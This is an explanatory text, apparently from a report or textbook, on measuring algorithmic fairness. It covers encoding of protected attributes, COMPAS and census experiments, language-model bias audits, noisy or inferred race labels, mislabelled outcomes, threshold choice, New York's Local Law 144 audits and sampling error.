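Target encoding replaces each category with the share of its training records that have label 1. It needs only one column, and its codes order the categories by that share. For the lender's groups P, Q and R, the codes would be .50, .50 and .25. A model that received only this column could not distinguish P from Q, whereas one-hot encoding would let it treat them differently.

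Target encoding works poorly for small groups. Only one of the five people is African-American, so the code for that group is that person's label. A model trained on such codes can learn to rely on them far too heavily. Developers commonly use two forms of regularization to limit this.

Smoothing pulls each code towards the overall rate, and pulls small groups furthest. For a group of n people, the smoothed code is

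**[n/(n + m)] × group's rate + [m/(n + m)] × overall rate,**

where the developer chooses m. The overall rate in the example is .40. With m = 1, the African-American code becomes ½ × 1 + ½ × .40 = .70, and the Caucasian code becomes ¾ × .33 + ¼ × .40 = .35. If m is very large, everyone's code is close to .40 and the column carries almost no information about ethnicity.

The other method adds a random number, drawn from a normal distribution, to each person's code during training but uses the exact codes at prediction time. The noise makes the code less predictive, so the model learns to give it less weight. If a linear regression predicted repayment in P and R from the target code alone, noise with a standard deviation of .3 would shrink the code's estimated effect to about an eighth of its size. The predicted repayment rates for the two groups would then be about .03 apart instead of .25.

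### Reducible and irreducible bias

Mougan and colleagues divide the unfairness that encoding can introduce into two parts. They analyse a simplified classifier whose only input is a person's group. It outputs 1 if more than half of that group has label 1, so everyone in a group gets the same decision.

Irreducible bias comes from real differences between the groups' rates. If 60% of one group would repay and 40% of another would, the classifier accepts everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, and the equal opportunity difference is 1. More data would not reduce this difference, because the classifier already has the right rates.

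Reducible bias comes from estimating a small group's rate badly. Suppose that 45% of a group would repay, but the training data contain only five of its members. There is a 41% chance that at least three of the five repaid, which would put the estimated rate above one half. With 500 members, the chance of an estimate above one half is about 1%.

An estimation error can also make the gap smaller. If the comparison group's rate is 60% and the small group's rate is wrongly estimated to be above one half, the classifier accepts everyone in both groups and the gap disappears. Smoothing makes a small group's code more stable, but in this analysis it can widen or narrow the gap, depending on how the model scores people whose codes are close to the overall rate.

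### Results on COMPAS and census data

The researchers then trained logistic regression, a neural network and gradient-boosted trees on half of their COMPAS records and tested them on the other half. For each kind of model, they compared one-hot encoding of ethnicity, target encoding at many strengths of regularization, and leaving ethnicity out.

All three of their fairness measures differ from the usual demographic parity difference and equalized odds difference. One is the equal opportunity difference, and another averages the absolute gaps in true and false positive rates. The measure they call "demographic parity" is the Wasserstein distance between two groups' score distributions, which is roughly how far one group's scores would have to move, on average, to match the other's. This distance can be small even when the groups' selection rates are far apart. If everyone in one group scored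 .49 and everyone in another scored .51, the distance would be .02, but a threshold of .5 would give selection rates of 0 and 1.

The total for each measure is the unweighted sum of the gaps between Caucasian defendants and each other ethnic group. Asian and Native American defendants each make up less than 1% of the data, but their gaps count as much as the gap for African-American defendants, who make up 44%. This makes the totals sensitive to the kind of estimation error that regularization is meant to reduce.

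Three results held for all three models on COMPAS:

- Including ethnicity improved prediction, as measured by the area under the curve.
- Including it also widened the fairness gaps, in some cases about tenfold.
- Adding a little noise to the target codes narrowed the gaps without noticeably worsening prediction. Beyond a certain point, more noise worsened prediction but did little for fairness.

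The paper reports gains in area under the curve of .04 to .8. The .8 is probably a misprint for .08, since random guessing scores .5 and the maximum is 1.

For logistic regression, noise with a standard deviation of about 0.3 was the best compromise. As the noise increased, predictions became much worse for Asian and Native American defendants but only slightly worse for African-American defendants.

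Smoothing narrowed the gaps for logistic regression and the neural network but barely changed them for gradient-boosted trees. Trees divide people by a series of cut-offs, so they can separate two groups whenever the codes differ, whether the codes are 1 and 0 or .70 and .20. Adding noise narrows the gaps for trees because it makes the groups' codes overlap.

The census test used 2014 records from California to predict whether a person's income exceeded $50,000, with race as the protected attribute. The published results cover only logistic regression. Encoding race improved prediction less than encoding ethnicity did on COMPAS, but it still widened the gaps substantially, and strong regularization narrowed them again.

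In Mougan and colleagues' experiments, target encoding without regularization performed about the same as one-hot encoding, and with the strongest regularization it often matched the model that never received the attribute. These results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that one-hot encoding consistently discriminates more than target encoding. Regularization largely controls how much the model uses ethnicity, and a setting near the middle kept most of the gain in prediction while avoiding much of the increase in unfairness. The COMPAS labels are the tool's own risk ratings and don't record who reoffended, so the gain on that dataset is in reproducing those ratings.

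Leaving the attribute out gave smaller gaps, which is consistent with the earlier census experiments, where removing sex narrowed the gap but did not come close to eliminating it.

The researchers also combined ethnicity and marital status into one attribute with 46 values, such as "African-American Single". In logistic regressions that did not receive the attribute being measured, the largest equal opportunity gap was .015 for ethnicity, .08 for marital status and .16 for the combined attribute. The increase therefore reflects the finer grouping of people, not an effect of encoding. When the models received the combined attribute, both encodings widened the gap further, and regularizing the target codes narrowed it again.

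How other inputs are encoded may matter less. Among their 61,440 models of public health insurance, Simson and colleagues compared one-hot with ordinal encoding for attributes that have a natural order, such as age bands. This choice was not among the ten largest influences on the equalized odds difference and explained at most 0.5% of its variation. The cutoff and the way they split the data together explained 77%. They always used one-hot encoding for race, so the experiment did not test different encodings of the protected attribute.

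### Records written as text

A language model accepts "sex: female" as text, so the developer doesn't need to convert it to a number. The developer still has to decide how to write the record, where to put the attribute and what else to include in the prompt, and these choices can affect the predictions much as an encoding does.

*DecodingTrust* (2023), an early and broad evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, reported both the demographic parity difference and the equalized odds difference. The researchers turned census records into lists of attributes and asked the models whether each person earned more than $50,000. For each test, they chose 200 people so that high earners were equally common in both groups.

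| Attribute | GPT-3.5, parity | GPT-3.5, equalized odds | GPT-4, parity | GPT-4, equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | .17 | .20 | .21 | .26 |
| Race | .14 | .17 | .16 | .28 |
| Age, above or below average | .09 | .15 | .14 | .20 |

With equal base rates, the parity gap can't exceed the equalized odds difference, and it doesn't in any row.

Adding solved examples to the prompt changed the gaps considerably. With 32 examples in which men and women were equally likely to be high earners, GPT-4's parity gap by sex was .10 and its equalized odds difference was .12. When every man in the examples was a high earner and no woman was, the figures were .28 and .34.

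Another of the paper's comparisons seems to overstate the benefit of balanced examples. On test data with a base-rate gap of .5, GPT-3.5's parity gap reportedly fell from .46 with no examples to .19 with 32. But elsewhere the paper gives the no-example result as .31 for a base-rate gap of .5, and as .46 (with the same accuracy, 73.0%) for a gap of 1. The .46 probably came from the wrong test set, and if so, the parity gap fell only from .31 to .19. With a base-rate gap of 1, no woman in the test data is a high earner, so women have no true positive rate and the equalized odds difference is undefined.

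Balanced test data can also make a language model look fairer than it would be in use. Li and colleagues ran the same methods on balanced and naturally distributed census samples. On the natural samples, the average parity gap was 138% larger and the average odds difference was 36% larger.

In their COMPAS tests, the parity gap by race for a newer model, GPT-4o-mini, depended heavily on the examples it was given. With no examples, it was about as accurate as four conventional models (64.3% against 64.6%), but its parity gap was .61 against .29. Across eight ways of choosing or labelling 16 examples, the gap ranged from .11 to .61, with accuracy of 60% and 62% at those extremes.

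### Changing the wording or format

Few studies isolate the effect of wording. A clean test would change only the phrasing or position of the protected attribute in each record and report both the demographic parity difference and the equalized odds difference. None of the studies below fully does this, but several come close.

*Accept or Deny?* (Azime, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on loan records from Ghana, Germany and the United States, presented in several formats. One lists "sex: female" among other fields, another uses phrases such as "sex is female", and a third is a sentence beginning "A 32-year-old female is applying for a loan". The researchers measured the gaps between men and women in selection rates and true positive rates. The more natural formats sometimes improved predictions but widened the gaps, and the effect varied by country and model. With eight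 solved examples in the prompt, the equal opportunity difference exceeded .10 for some formats on the Ghanaian data.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. Many of the models approved or refused nearly everyone, so their gaps were bound to be near zero. The researchers also tested a program that decided at random, which should have had gaps close to zero. Its equal opportunity difference was .38 in Germany and .35 in the United States, larger than that of any language model given records in the default format. Chance would rarely produce gaps that large in test sets of about 200 and 290 people, so there may be a mistake in the calculation.

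A prompt can also change the gaps by drawing attention to one part of the record. In *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026) used records of 471 homeless people to predict which of four housing outcomes each would reach. They added a cue to the prompt about the most predictive feature, the person's best earlier housing placement. For one fine-tuned Llama model that also read summaries of caseworkers' notes, the cue left accuracy at 68.6% but raised the largest equal opportunity gap from .097 to .470. Without the summaries, the cue lowered the gap from .209 to .157.

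The test set had only about 71 people, roughly 14 of them women, spread over four outcomes, so a few changed predictions could account for much of the jump to .470. Lee and colleagues also tried including and excluding the protected attributes, and writing one date in two formats, but neither change consistently improved accuracy or fairness.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) ran much larger experiments on how a model learns a user's identity. They sent 14.8 million requests for advice about health, salaries and the law to three models, including GPT-5.2. They signalled race through a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement, then divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for white users, which is a form of the demographic parity ratio. The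 study has no equivalent of equalized odds because the requests, unlike records, have no known outcomes.

In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two signals gave statistically clear gaps in opposite directions. An audit using only one signal would have disagreed with the majority about the direction of the gap 32% of the time for race and 23% of the time for gender.

One reason is that the models often did not recognize the user's race from the signal. When a prompt stated that the user was Black, GPT-5.2 identified the user's race correctly 99% of the time. It did so 9% to 36% of the time from names, depending on the list of names, and less than 2% of the time from earlier conversations. The signals also differed in ways unrelated to race. Dialect changed the wording of the request, and OLMo-2 gave different answers to requests in African American English even though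 it never identified those users as Black. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several signals and reporting each result separately, along with the range.

Even an explicit label changes the wording of the prompt as well as the stated identity. *Compared to What?* (2026) examined this with 70 yes-or-no decision scenarios. Describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of a "yes" from the larger of two Llama models by 1.00, enough to move a 50% chance to 73%. But the effects of stated demographics on Llama 3.1 were statistically indistinguishable from the effect of a paraphrase that changed the text by a similar amount. A gap like this is therefore weak evidence that the model is responding to race as such. Whatever its cause, the gap would still matter to applicants, because a lender that always worded its prompts the same way would approve some groups more often than others.

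## Errors in recorded groups and outcomes

Some records list people in the wrong group, and many auditors have to guess people's groups because nobody recorded them. Outcome records contain mistakes too. Any of these errors, which the calculations so far have mostly ignored, can change a measured gap even if the decisions stay the same.

### Random errors in group records

Suppose a clerk sometimes enters the wrong group, and within each true group these mistakes have nothing to do with who gets a loan. Call the true groups 1 and 0, with selection rates s₁ and s₀. Let q₁ be the share of true group 1 members among people recorded as 1, and q₀ their share among people recorded as 0. Each recorded group is a mixture of the two true groups, so the recorded groups' selection rates are

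q₁s₁ + (1 − q₁)s₀ and q₀s₁ + (1 − q₀)s₀.

Subtracting the second from the first gives

**observed gap = (q₁ − q₀) × true gap.**

If the groups are the same size and the clerk records the wrong group for 10% of the people in each, q₁ is .90 and q₀ is .10. A true gap of .275 is then measured as .22.

The measured gap shrinks more when one group is smaller than the other. With 1,000 people in P and 400 in R, a 10% error rate puts 100 of P's members in R's records and 40 of R's members in P's. P's members then make up 96% of the people recorded as P and 22% of those recorded as R, so the measured gap is .74 times the true gap, or .20. If R made up 1% of applicants, the same error rate would reduce the measured gap to about .02, because most people recorded as R would belong to P.

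Equalized odds compares people with the same outcome, so q₁ and q₀ have to be calculated separately for repayers and non-repayers. P has five times as many repayers as R, so among repayers the factor is .62 and the true positive rate gap falls from .20 to .12. The groups are closer in size among non-repayers, so the factor there is .78 and the false positive rate gap falls from .10 to .08. The same clerical errors therefore reduce the equalized odds difference by 38%, compared with 26% for the demographic parity difference.

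Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, prove this scaling rule and apply it to training. If the factor is .74, a developer who wants a true parity gap of at most .05 should train the model to a gap of at most .037 on the recorded groups. Existing methods can estimate the factor from the faulty records. *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2020) presents a training method that also handles several attributes at once and attributes with more than two values.

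### Inferring race from names and addresses

American lenders generally cannot collect applicants' race for credit cards or car loans, although they must for mortgages. Auditors often estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). This method looks up the racial make-up of people with the applicant's surname in census tables, then adjusts it for where the applicant lives:

Pr(race | surname, area) ∝ Pr(race | surname) × Pr(area | race).

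The CFPB used BISG in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank in 2013 over car loans. Insurance regulators in Colorado and New York have also considered inferring race this way, according to *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026).

The formula assumes that surname and area are unrelated among people of the same race. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) lists reasons they might be related: relatives often live near each other, people of similar wealth cluster, and broad categories such as "Asian" combine ethnic groups with different surnames and neighbourhoods.

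A more serious problem for measuring gaps is that an address can predict both the applicant's race and the lender's decision. The errors in recorded race are then related to the decision, and the scaling rule no longer applies. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The rich one has 70 people from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged group, and the poor one has the reverse. An auditor who knows only addresses assigns everyone in the rich neighbourhood to the advantaged group and everyone in the poor one to the disadvantaged group.

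If the lender accepts everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, the true parity gap is .70 − .30 = .40, but the auditor measures 1.00. The 30 disadvantaged people who got loans are exactly the ones the auditor misclassifies.

The auditor could instead count people fractionally, so that each person in the rich neighbourhood adds 0.7 to the advantaged group and 0.3 to the other group. The table compares the two methods. The first two policies are from Chen and colleagues, and the other two are added for comparison.

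| Lending policy | True gap | Everyone assigned to one group | Everyone counted fractionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts all in the rich area, none in the poor area | .40 | 1.00 | .40 |
| Favours the disadvantaged group by 10 points within each area | .10 | .46 | .18 |
| Favours the advantaged group by 10 points within each area | .30 | .54 | .22 |
| Ignores area; accepts 80% of one group and 40% of the other | .40 | .16 | .06 |

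Only the last policy satisfies the condition for the scaling rule, and its gap between assigned groups is .4 times the true gap. Fractional counting gives the exact gap when people in the same area have the same chance of a loan regardless of group. It understates the gap if the disadvantaged group also does worse than others in the same area, and overstates it if that group does better.

Chen and colleagues then tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, in which applicants had reported their race. They estimated each applicant's race using only the racial make-up of the applicant's census tract. Assigning people to groups overstated the gaps, while fractional counting understated them. The overstatement tended to grow when they required more certainty before assigning a race. Raising the required probability from .5 to .9 also increased the share of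 applicants left out from 6.5% to 63%.

Xin and colleagues found errors in both directions in one dataset. They linked 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who had reported their own race, to the average car insurance premium for people of their age and sex in their ZIP code. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters' based on self-reported race, and $3.42 higher based on race inferred from first names, surnames and addresses.

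To isolate the effect of misclassification, the researchers gave each voter the average premium of their true racial group and compared the inferred groups again. The gap was only $1.71, close to what the scaling rule predicts. With actual premiums, the link between errors and local prices widened the gap by more than misclassification alone had narrowed it. After adjusting for age, sex and local economic conditions, the gap was still larger by inferred race ($2.27) than by reported race ($1.74).

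This was hard to foresee from the accuracy of the inferred labels. About 74% of the voters labelled Black were Black, which Xin and colleagues call relatively high, but the method also labelled 32% of all Black voters as white.

### Bounds and corrections

An auditor who has only proxies for race usually cannot calculate the true gap, even with unlimited data. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, prove this for both selection rates and error rates. The auditor has one dataset that links proxies to decisions and another that links proxies to race, but neither links race to decisions.

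The policy in the table that favours the advantaged group by 10 points has a true gap of .30, but the auditor can't determine this from the totals. The auditor knows that 77 people in the rich neighbourhood got loans and that 70 of the 100 residents there are advantaged, but not which residents got the loans. The gap would be .86 if as many of the loans as possible went to advantaged people in both neighbourhoods, and −.06 if as few as possible did.

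Kallus and colleagues calculated such ranges for 14,903 mortgage applications, using county and income as proxies for race. All the ranges comparing one race with the rest were wide and included zero. Their other test, on 4,891 patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, was more informative because genetic variants predict both race and the right dose. It showed that a dosing algorithm was less likely to correctly recommend a high dose for Asian patients than for others.

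A small sample with known race can narrow the range considerably. Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, calculate two estimates from the inferred probabilities. One counts people fractionally, and the other is the slope of a regression of decisions on those probabilities. The true gap lies between them if two relationships have the same sign:

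- among people with the same inferred probability, the relationship between true group and decision
- among people in the same true group, the relationship between inferred probability and decision

The researchers check the signs on the sample with known race. They tested the method on models that predicted voter turnout in six states, using 150,000 people per state and the true race of 1,500. Their ranges for the gaps in selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate all contained the true value, allowing for sampling error. The ranges were on average 3.8 times narrower than those from Kallus and colleagues' method, and almost always showed which group had the higher rate. But the method requires the people with known race to resemble everyone else, and volunteers in a company survey may not.

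Another option is to make a stronger assumption and calculate a single estimate. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, assume that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race, location and other recorded characteristics. Under that assumption, differences in outcomes between neighbours with different surnames can be used to estimate differences between races. Among North Carolina voters, the true gap between Black and white people in Democratic registration was 54.6 percentage points. The most popular existing method gave an estimate of 24.1 points, and the paper's method gave 48.5.

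The assumption fails if decision-makers discriminate by name, or if a broad racial category hides groups with different surnames and incomes. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) suggests using surnames alone when location causes the violation, which avoids the bias from location but makes the estimates less precise.

Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, extend the error formula for fractional counting to false positive and false negative rates. The error in the true positive rate depends on the average error in the inferred probabilities among accepted repayers and among refused repayers. Suppose P and R together have 460 accepted repayers and 140 refused repayers, and a proxy overstates R's share of the accepted repayers by two percentage points and understates its share of the refused repayers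 by two points. R's true positive rate would appear to be .65 instead of .60, and its gap with P would appear to be .14 instead of .20. If the proxy overstated both shares by two points, the gap would appear to be .18.

An auditor cannot observe these errors without knowing people's race, so Wastvedt and colleagues recommend trying a range of plausible values. They did this for an algorithm that predicts osteoporosis, using records of 100,000 women on Medicare. When they assumed that errors in race were unrelated to errors in prediction, the false positive rates of four racial and ethnic groups differed somewhat. When they assumed instead that the two were perfectly related and that the inferred group shares were off by 20%, the ranges of possible rates for all four groups overlapped. BISG is also much less accurate for some groups than for others. In earlier research, its area under the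 curve was .93 or above for the four largest groups but .61 for American Indian and Alaska Native people.

Quantification methods estimate the make-up of a whole set of people without trying to classify each person correctly. Suppose a program recognises 80% of R's members and wrongly labels 10% of P's members as R. Among the 590 people the lender accepted from the two groups, it would label 122, or 20.7%, as R. A standard correction gives R's actual share:

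(.207 − .10)/(.80 − .10) = .153, or 90 people.

Doing the same for the refused applicants gives 310 people in R, so the correct selection rate is .225. Without the correction, the parity gap would be .19 instead of .275. The correction works only if the program has the same error rates among accepted and refused applicants, or if the auditor measures the two sets of rates separately.

*Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, 2021) found that quantification methods measured demographic parity more accurately than assigning people to groups or counting them fractionally. This held in five kinds of test, including some in which the population had changed since training. Two of the methods gave precise estimates for groups but were poor at identifying which group an individual belonged to, which makes them harder to misuse.

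### Randomizing groups for privacy

An organisation can protect people's privacy by deliberately adding errors to the group records. With randomized response, each person reports their true group with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the other group otherwise. A smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 1, about 27% of reports are wrong, and a parity gap of .275 between groups of equal size would be measured as .13. The organisation knows the error rate and can scale the gap back up, but this more than doubles any sampling error.

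Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2025), in *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy*, prove that randomizing the groups in this way never increases the difference in base rates between recorded groups. They also find the randomization that reduces this difference most at a given privacy level. With two groups, members of the larger group report either group with probability .5, and members of the smaller group report their true group with probability 1 − e^(−ε)/2, which is .82 at ε = 1. For P and R, this would reduce the difference from .25 to .07, compared with .10 for randomized response.

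That changes only the records, since the true groups still repay at different rates. It is more useful to test whether a model trained on the randomized groups has smaller gaps between the true groups, and Ghoukasian and Asoodeh found that it often does. On COMPAS, at ε = 1, their method had a parity gap of 24.3 percentage points, compared with 26.8 for a leading method that adjusts predictions after training. Both had an accuracy of 68.1%. The advantage on census income data was only half a point.

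On German credit records, the privacy method was more accurate than a method that reweights the training data (76.3% against 70.4%), but the average of its true and false positive gaps was larger (20.6 points against 17.2). As with noisy target encoding, randomization probably works by making the group column less useful to the model. It does nothing about other columns that act as proxies for the group.

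### Mislabelled outcomes

Errors in outcome labels don't affect a demographic parity difference calculated from existing decisions, but they can greatly change an equalized odds difference, depending on which people are mislabeled.

Suppose a credit bureau attaches other people's unpaid debts to 20 of R's 100 repayers, so the records show those 20 as non-repayers. P's labels are all correct, and the lender's decisions stay the same.

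| Whose labels are wrong | R's true positive rate | R's false positive rate | Equalized odds difference, P and R | Demographic parity difference, P and R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | .60 | .10 | .20 | .275 |
| 20 refused repayers | .75 | .09 | .11 | .275 |
| 20 accepted repayers | .50 | .16 | .30 | .275 |
| 12 accepted and 8 refused repayers | .60 | .13 | .20 | .275 |

If the errors affect applicants who were refused but would have repaid, half of the lender's wrong refusals appear correct, and the equalized odds difference falls by nearly half. If the errors instead affect accepted applicants who repaid, good loans look like bad ones and the difference rises to .30.

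In the last row, the errors affect the same share of accepted and refused repayers. R's true positive rate is correct because the people still recorded as repayers are a fair sample of all repayers. Its false positive rate is too high because the recorded non-repayers now include some repayers, whom the lender accepts more often than non-repayers. The equalized odds difference stays at .20 because it is the larger of the two gaps, which in this case is the gap in true positive rates.

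The direction of the error can be hard to guess in real data. The label in Wastvedt and colleagues' osteoporosis study is a diagnosis within six months of a fracture. A woman with osteoporosis whose doctor never tests for it counts as healthy, so she is recorded as a false positive if the algorithm flags her and as a correct negative if it doesn't. A group with poor access to testing could therefore appear to have more false alarms or fewer missed cases than it really does.

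### Outcomes known only for accepted people

A lender normally has no repayment record for the people it refuses, so it could not calculate a true positive rate for P or R from its own records. R's rate is 60 divided by the sum of 60 and the number of refused applicants who would have repaid. Since R has 310 refused applicants, its rate could be anywhere from .16 to 1. P's rate could be anywhere from .44 to 1.

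Leaving out the refused applicants makes the equalized odds difference zero regardless of how the lender treated each group. Everyone who remains received a loan, so the true and false positive rates are both 1 in every group. Kallus and colleagues' mortgage data included the lenders' decisions but not defaults, so they could study only demographic parity.

The problem is less obvious when a lender tests a new model on its past borrowers. Suppose that in both P and R, the new model would approve 90% of the repayers the old model accepted and 30% of those it refused. Among past borrowers, the true positive rate is .90 in both groups, so the test shows no gap. But the old model refused 20% of P's repayers and 40% of R's, so the rate among all repayers is .78 in P and .66 in R. The test misses this gap because its data exclude everyone the old model refused.

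The lender could consult other lenders' records. It could also approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, accepting some losses to find out how many repay.

### Where the outcome changes from 0 to 1

Many outcome labels divide a continuous quantity at a chosen threshold, and moving that threshold changes who counts as a positive case. In the original census income task, the threshold is $50,000 a year. Ding, Hardt and colleagues criticised this choice in *Retiring Adult* (2021), which introduced the ACSIncome data and showed that fairness results depend on the threshold.

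Suppose a classifier treats men and women with similar incomes alike. It selects 10% of people earning under $26,000, 50% of those earning from $26,000 to $50,000, and 80% of those earning more. There are 100 people of each sex:

| | Under $26,000 | $26,000 to $50,000 | Over $50,000 | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 30 | 40 | 30 | 47 |
| Women | 60 | 30 | 10 | 29 |

The demographic parity difference is .18 wherever the line is. With the line at $50,000, the true positive rate is .80 for both sexes, so equal opportunity holds. The false positive rates are .33 for men and .23 for women, and the equalized odds difference is .10. With the line at $26,000, the false positive rates are equal, but the true positive rates are .63 and .575, so equal opportunity no longer holds. The equalized odds difference is .05.

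Both gaps arise because the label puts people with quite different incomes in the same class. With the cutoff at $50,000, a larger share of men than women labelled 0 earn between $26,000 and $50,000, where the classifier selects half of everyone. A finer label would show that men and women in the same income band have the same chance of selection.

If the developer also trains the classifier on the new label, the decisions change, and the parity difference can change too. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh set the income threshold at $26,000 in data they still call Adult, so their gaps are not directly comparable with those from studies that use $50,000.

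A cutoff can also hide the size of an error in medical data. Kallus and colleagues classified both the correct warfarin dose and the algorithm's recommended dose as high or low, using a cutoff of 35 milligrams a week. Recommending 34 milligrams to a patient who needs 36 therefore counts as an error, while recommending 36 to a patient who needs 60 counts as correct.

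## Thresholds, small groups and changing populations

A gap computed from accurate records still describes only one cutoff and one set of people. If the lender later raises its cutoff, or the economy changes how many applicants repay, the gaps can differ from those in the audit. An audit of a few hundred people can also give a misleading value by chance.

### How the gaps move along a score

Suppose the lender used a score with a cutoff of 620, and R's scores were 40 points lower than P's among people with the same outcome. The two groups would then have the same ROC curve, but every cutoff would be stricter for R.

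| Cutoff | P's T and F | R's T and F | Demographic parity difference | R's selection rate over P's | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 540 | 1.00, .60 | .95, .35 | .30 | .63 | .25 |
| 580 | .95, .35 | .80, .20 | .30 | .54 | .15 |
| 620 | .80, .20 | .60, .10 | .275 | .45 | .20 |
| 660 | .60, .10 | .35, .04 | .23 | .34 | .25 |
| 700 | .35, .04 | .10, .01 | .16 | .17 | .25 |

Raising the cutoff from 620 to 700 cuts the parity difference to .16, but it also makes R's applicants only 17% as likely as P's to get a loan, down from 45%. The parity difference shrinks because the lender accepts few people from either group. The equalized odds difference is .25 at both ends of the table, but it comes from the gap in false positive rates at 540 and the gap in true positive rates at 700.

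Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, found a similar pattern in a neural network that reads chest X-rays. For the label "no finding", the areas under the ROC curves did not differ significantly between racial groups. But at a single threshold, the false positive rates did differ significantly, because the threshold fell at different points on similar curves.

Moving the cutoff can also create a gap where there was none. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Retiring ΔDP*, give an example of four people, with scores of .35 and .55 in one group and .45 and .65 in the other. A cutoff of .5 selects one person from each group. A cutoff of .6 selects only the person with .65, so the parity difference rises from zero to .50. (The paper prints .67.)

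### The median rule in New York

The rules under New York City's Local Law 144 require auditors of hiring tools that produce scores to compare the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates. An employer might use a different cutoff when choosing whom to advance.

Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, tested how much this matters. The researchers work at Holistic AI, the company behind the fairness library mentioned earlier. They used data on 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company that had trained ten models to score people from 0 to 100 and used a cutoff of 50. With ten models and two attributes, gender and ethnicity, there were 20 cases to check against the four-fifths rule. In four of them, the median and the cutoff of 50 gave different verdicts for one group:

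| Model | Group | Ratio at the median | Ratio at a score of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | .800 | .786 |
| 2 | Asian | .799 | .912 |
| 3 | Two or more ethnicities | .852 | .746 |
| 5 | Two or more ethnicities | .879 | .775 |

In the first case, the two ratios are almost the same but fall on either side of .80. The other three cases are more serious. With model 3, an employer could publish a ratio of .85 for candidates of two or more ethnicities while the ratio in its actual decisions was .75. An earlier draft of the city's rules compared average scores, which would have flagged none of the four groups.

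Comparing groups by their median or average score can miss large differences at other cutoffs. In one of the paper's invented examples, two groups both average 50, but one has a standard deviation of 6 and the other 14. Exactly half of each group scores above 50, but about 5% of the first group and 24% of the second score above 60. An employer that took only top scorers would therefore strongly favour the second group, while one that rejected only people below 40 would favour the first.

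Filippi and colleagues propose two measures that cover every cutoff. The first is the average ratio over all possible selection rates for the whole pool, and the second is the share of those selection rates at which the ratio is at least .8. For candidates of two or more ethnicities under model 3, the measures are .83 and .65, so about a third of the possible selection rates would fail the four-fifths rule. An auditor can give more weight to the rates an employer is likely to use. If the employer has already fixed its cutoff, the researchers agree that the audit should use it.

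### Comparing whole score distributions

Han and colleagues take a similar approach with differences instead of ratios. For each group, they plot the share of people who score at or below each value. The vertical distance between the two curves at any score is the demographic parity difference at that cutoff, so the area between the curves is the average difference over all cutoffs from 0 to 1. They call this area ABCC, and it is zero only if the two groups have identical score distributions. The largest vertical distance is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, one of several measures that *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* lists from earlier work. That paper's own test is to train a second classifier to predict people's group and use the area under its ROC curve to judge whether it succeeds.

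ABCC equals the Wasserstein distance that Mougan and colleagues used, so it too can be small when the gap at one cutoff is large. It also changes if a developer stretches or compresses the score scale. A companion measure, ABPC, avoids this by comparing density curves, but the auditor has to estimate those curves by smoothing the data, which makes the result less precise.

Han and colleagues used both measures to re-test methods for reducing unfairness. On survey records about employment, a penalty on the gap between men's and women's average predictions reduced that gap from 6.7 percentage points to 0.4. ABCC fell only from 7.1 to 3.3, because the distributions of predictions still differed, and selection rates therefore differed at many cutoffs. Training the model against a second network, which was trained to predict people's sex from the model's predictions, reduced ABCC to 1.0, but accuracy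 fell from 81.8% to 77.7%.

In *Decision-centric fairness*, De Vos, Van Belle and colleagues (2025) argue that covering every cutoff is too strict. A company that offers discounts to the customers most likely to leave will never act on low scores, so a gap among low scorers affects nobody. De Vos and colleagues measure the area only over the cutoffs the company might use, and train models to reduce the gap there. In the lender's table, the average parity difference is .25 over all five cutoffs and .22 over the top three. This approach suits organisations whose budgets, and therefore cutoffs, change from month to month.

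### How far chance can move a gap

R's true positive rate of .60 comes from only 100 repayers. If the lender's applicants are a sample from a larger population, another sample would give a somewhat different rate. The standard error of the gap between two groups' rates measures this variation:

**standard error = √[T₀(1 − T₀)/n₀ + T₁(1 − T₁)/n₁],**

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of repayers in the two groups. For P and R, this is √(.80 × .20/500 + .60 × .40/100) = .052. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured gap, so it runs from about .10 to .30.

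R accounts for 88% of the variance inside the square root, so more data on P would hardly narrow the margin. The lender would need about 730 repayers in R, or roughly 2,900 applicants, to reduce it from .10 to .05. The parity difference is more precise, with an interval from about .22 to .33, because it uses everyone in each group.

Zhang and Chu found that intervals also helped identify fragile audit results. They ran the same models under different numerical settings and checked whether each gap stayed on the same side of a .05 limit. The gap crossed the limit in 6 of the 17 cases where the 95% interval contained .05, and in none of the other 43. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because most of the contrast came from conventional models rather than language models, and many of the cases shared the same records.

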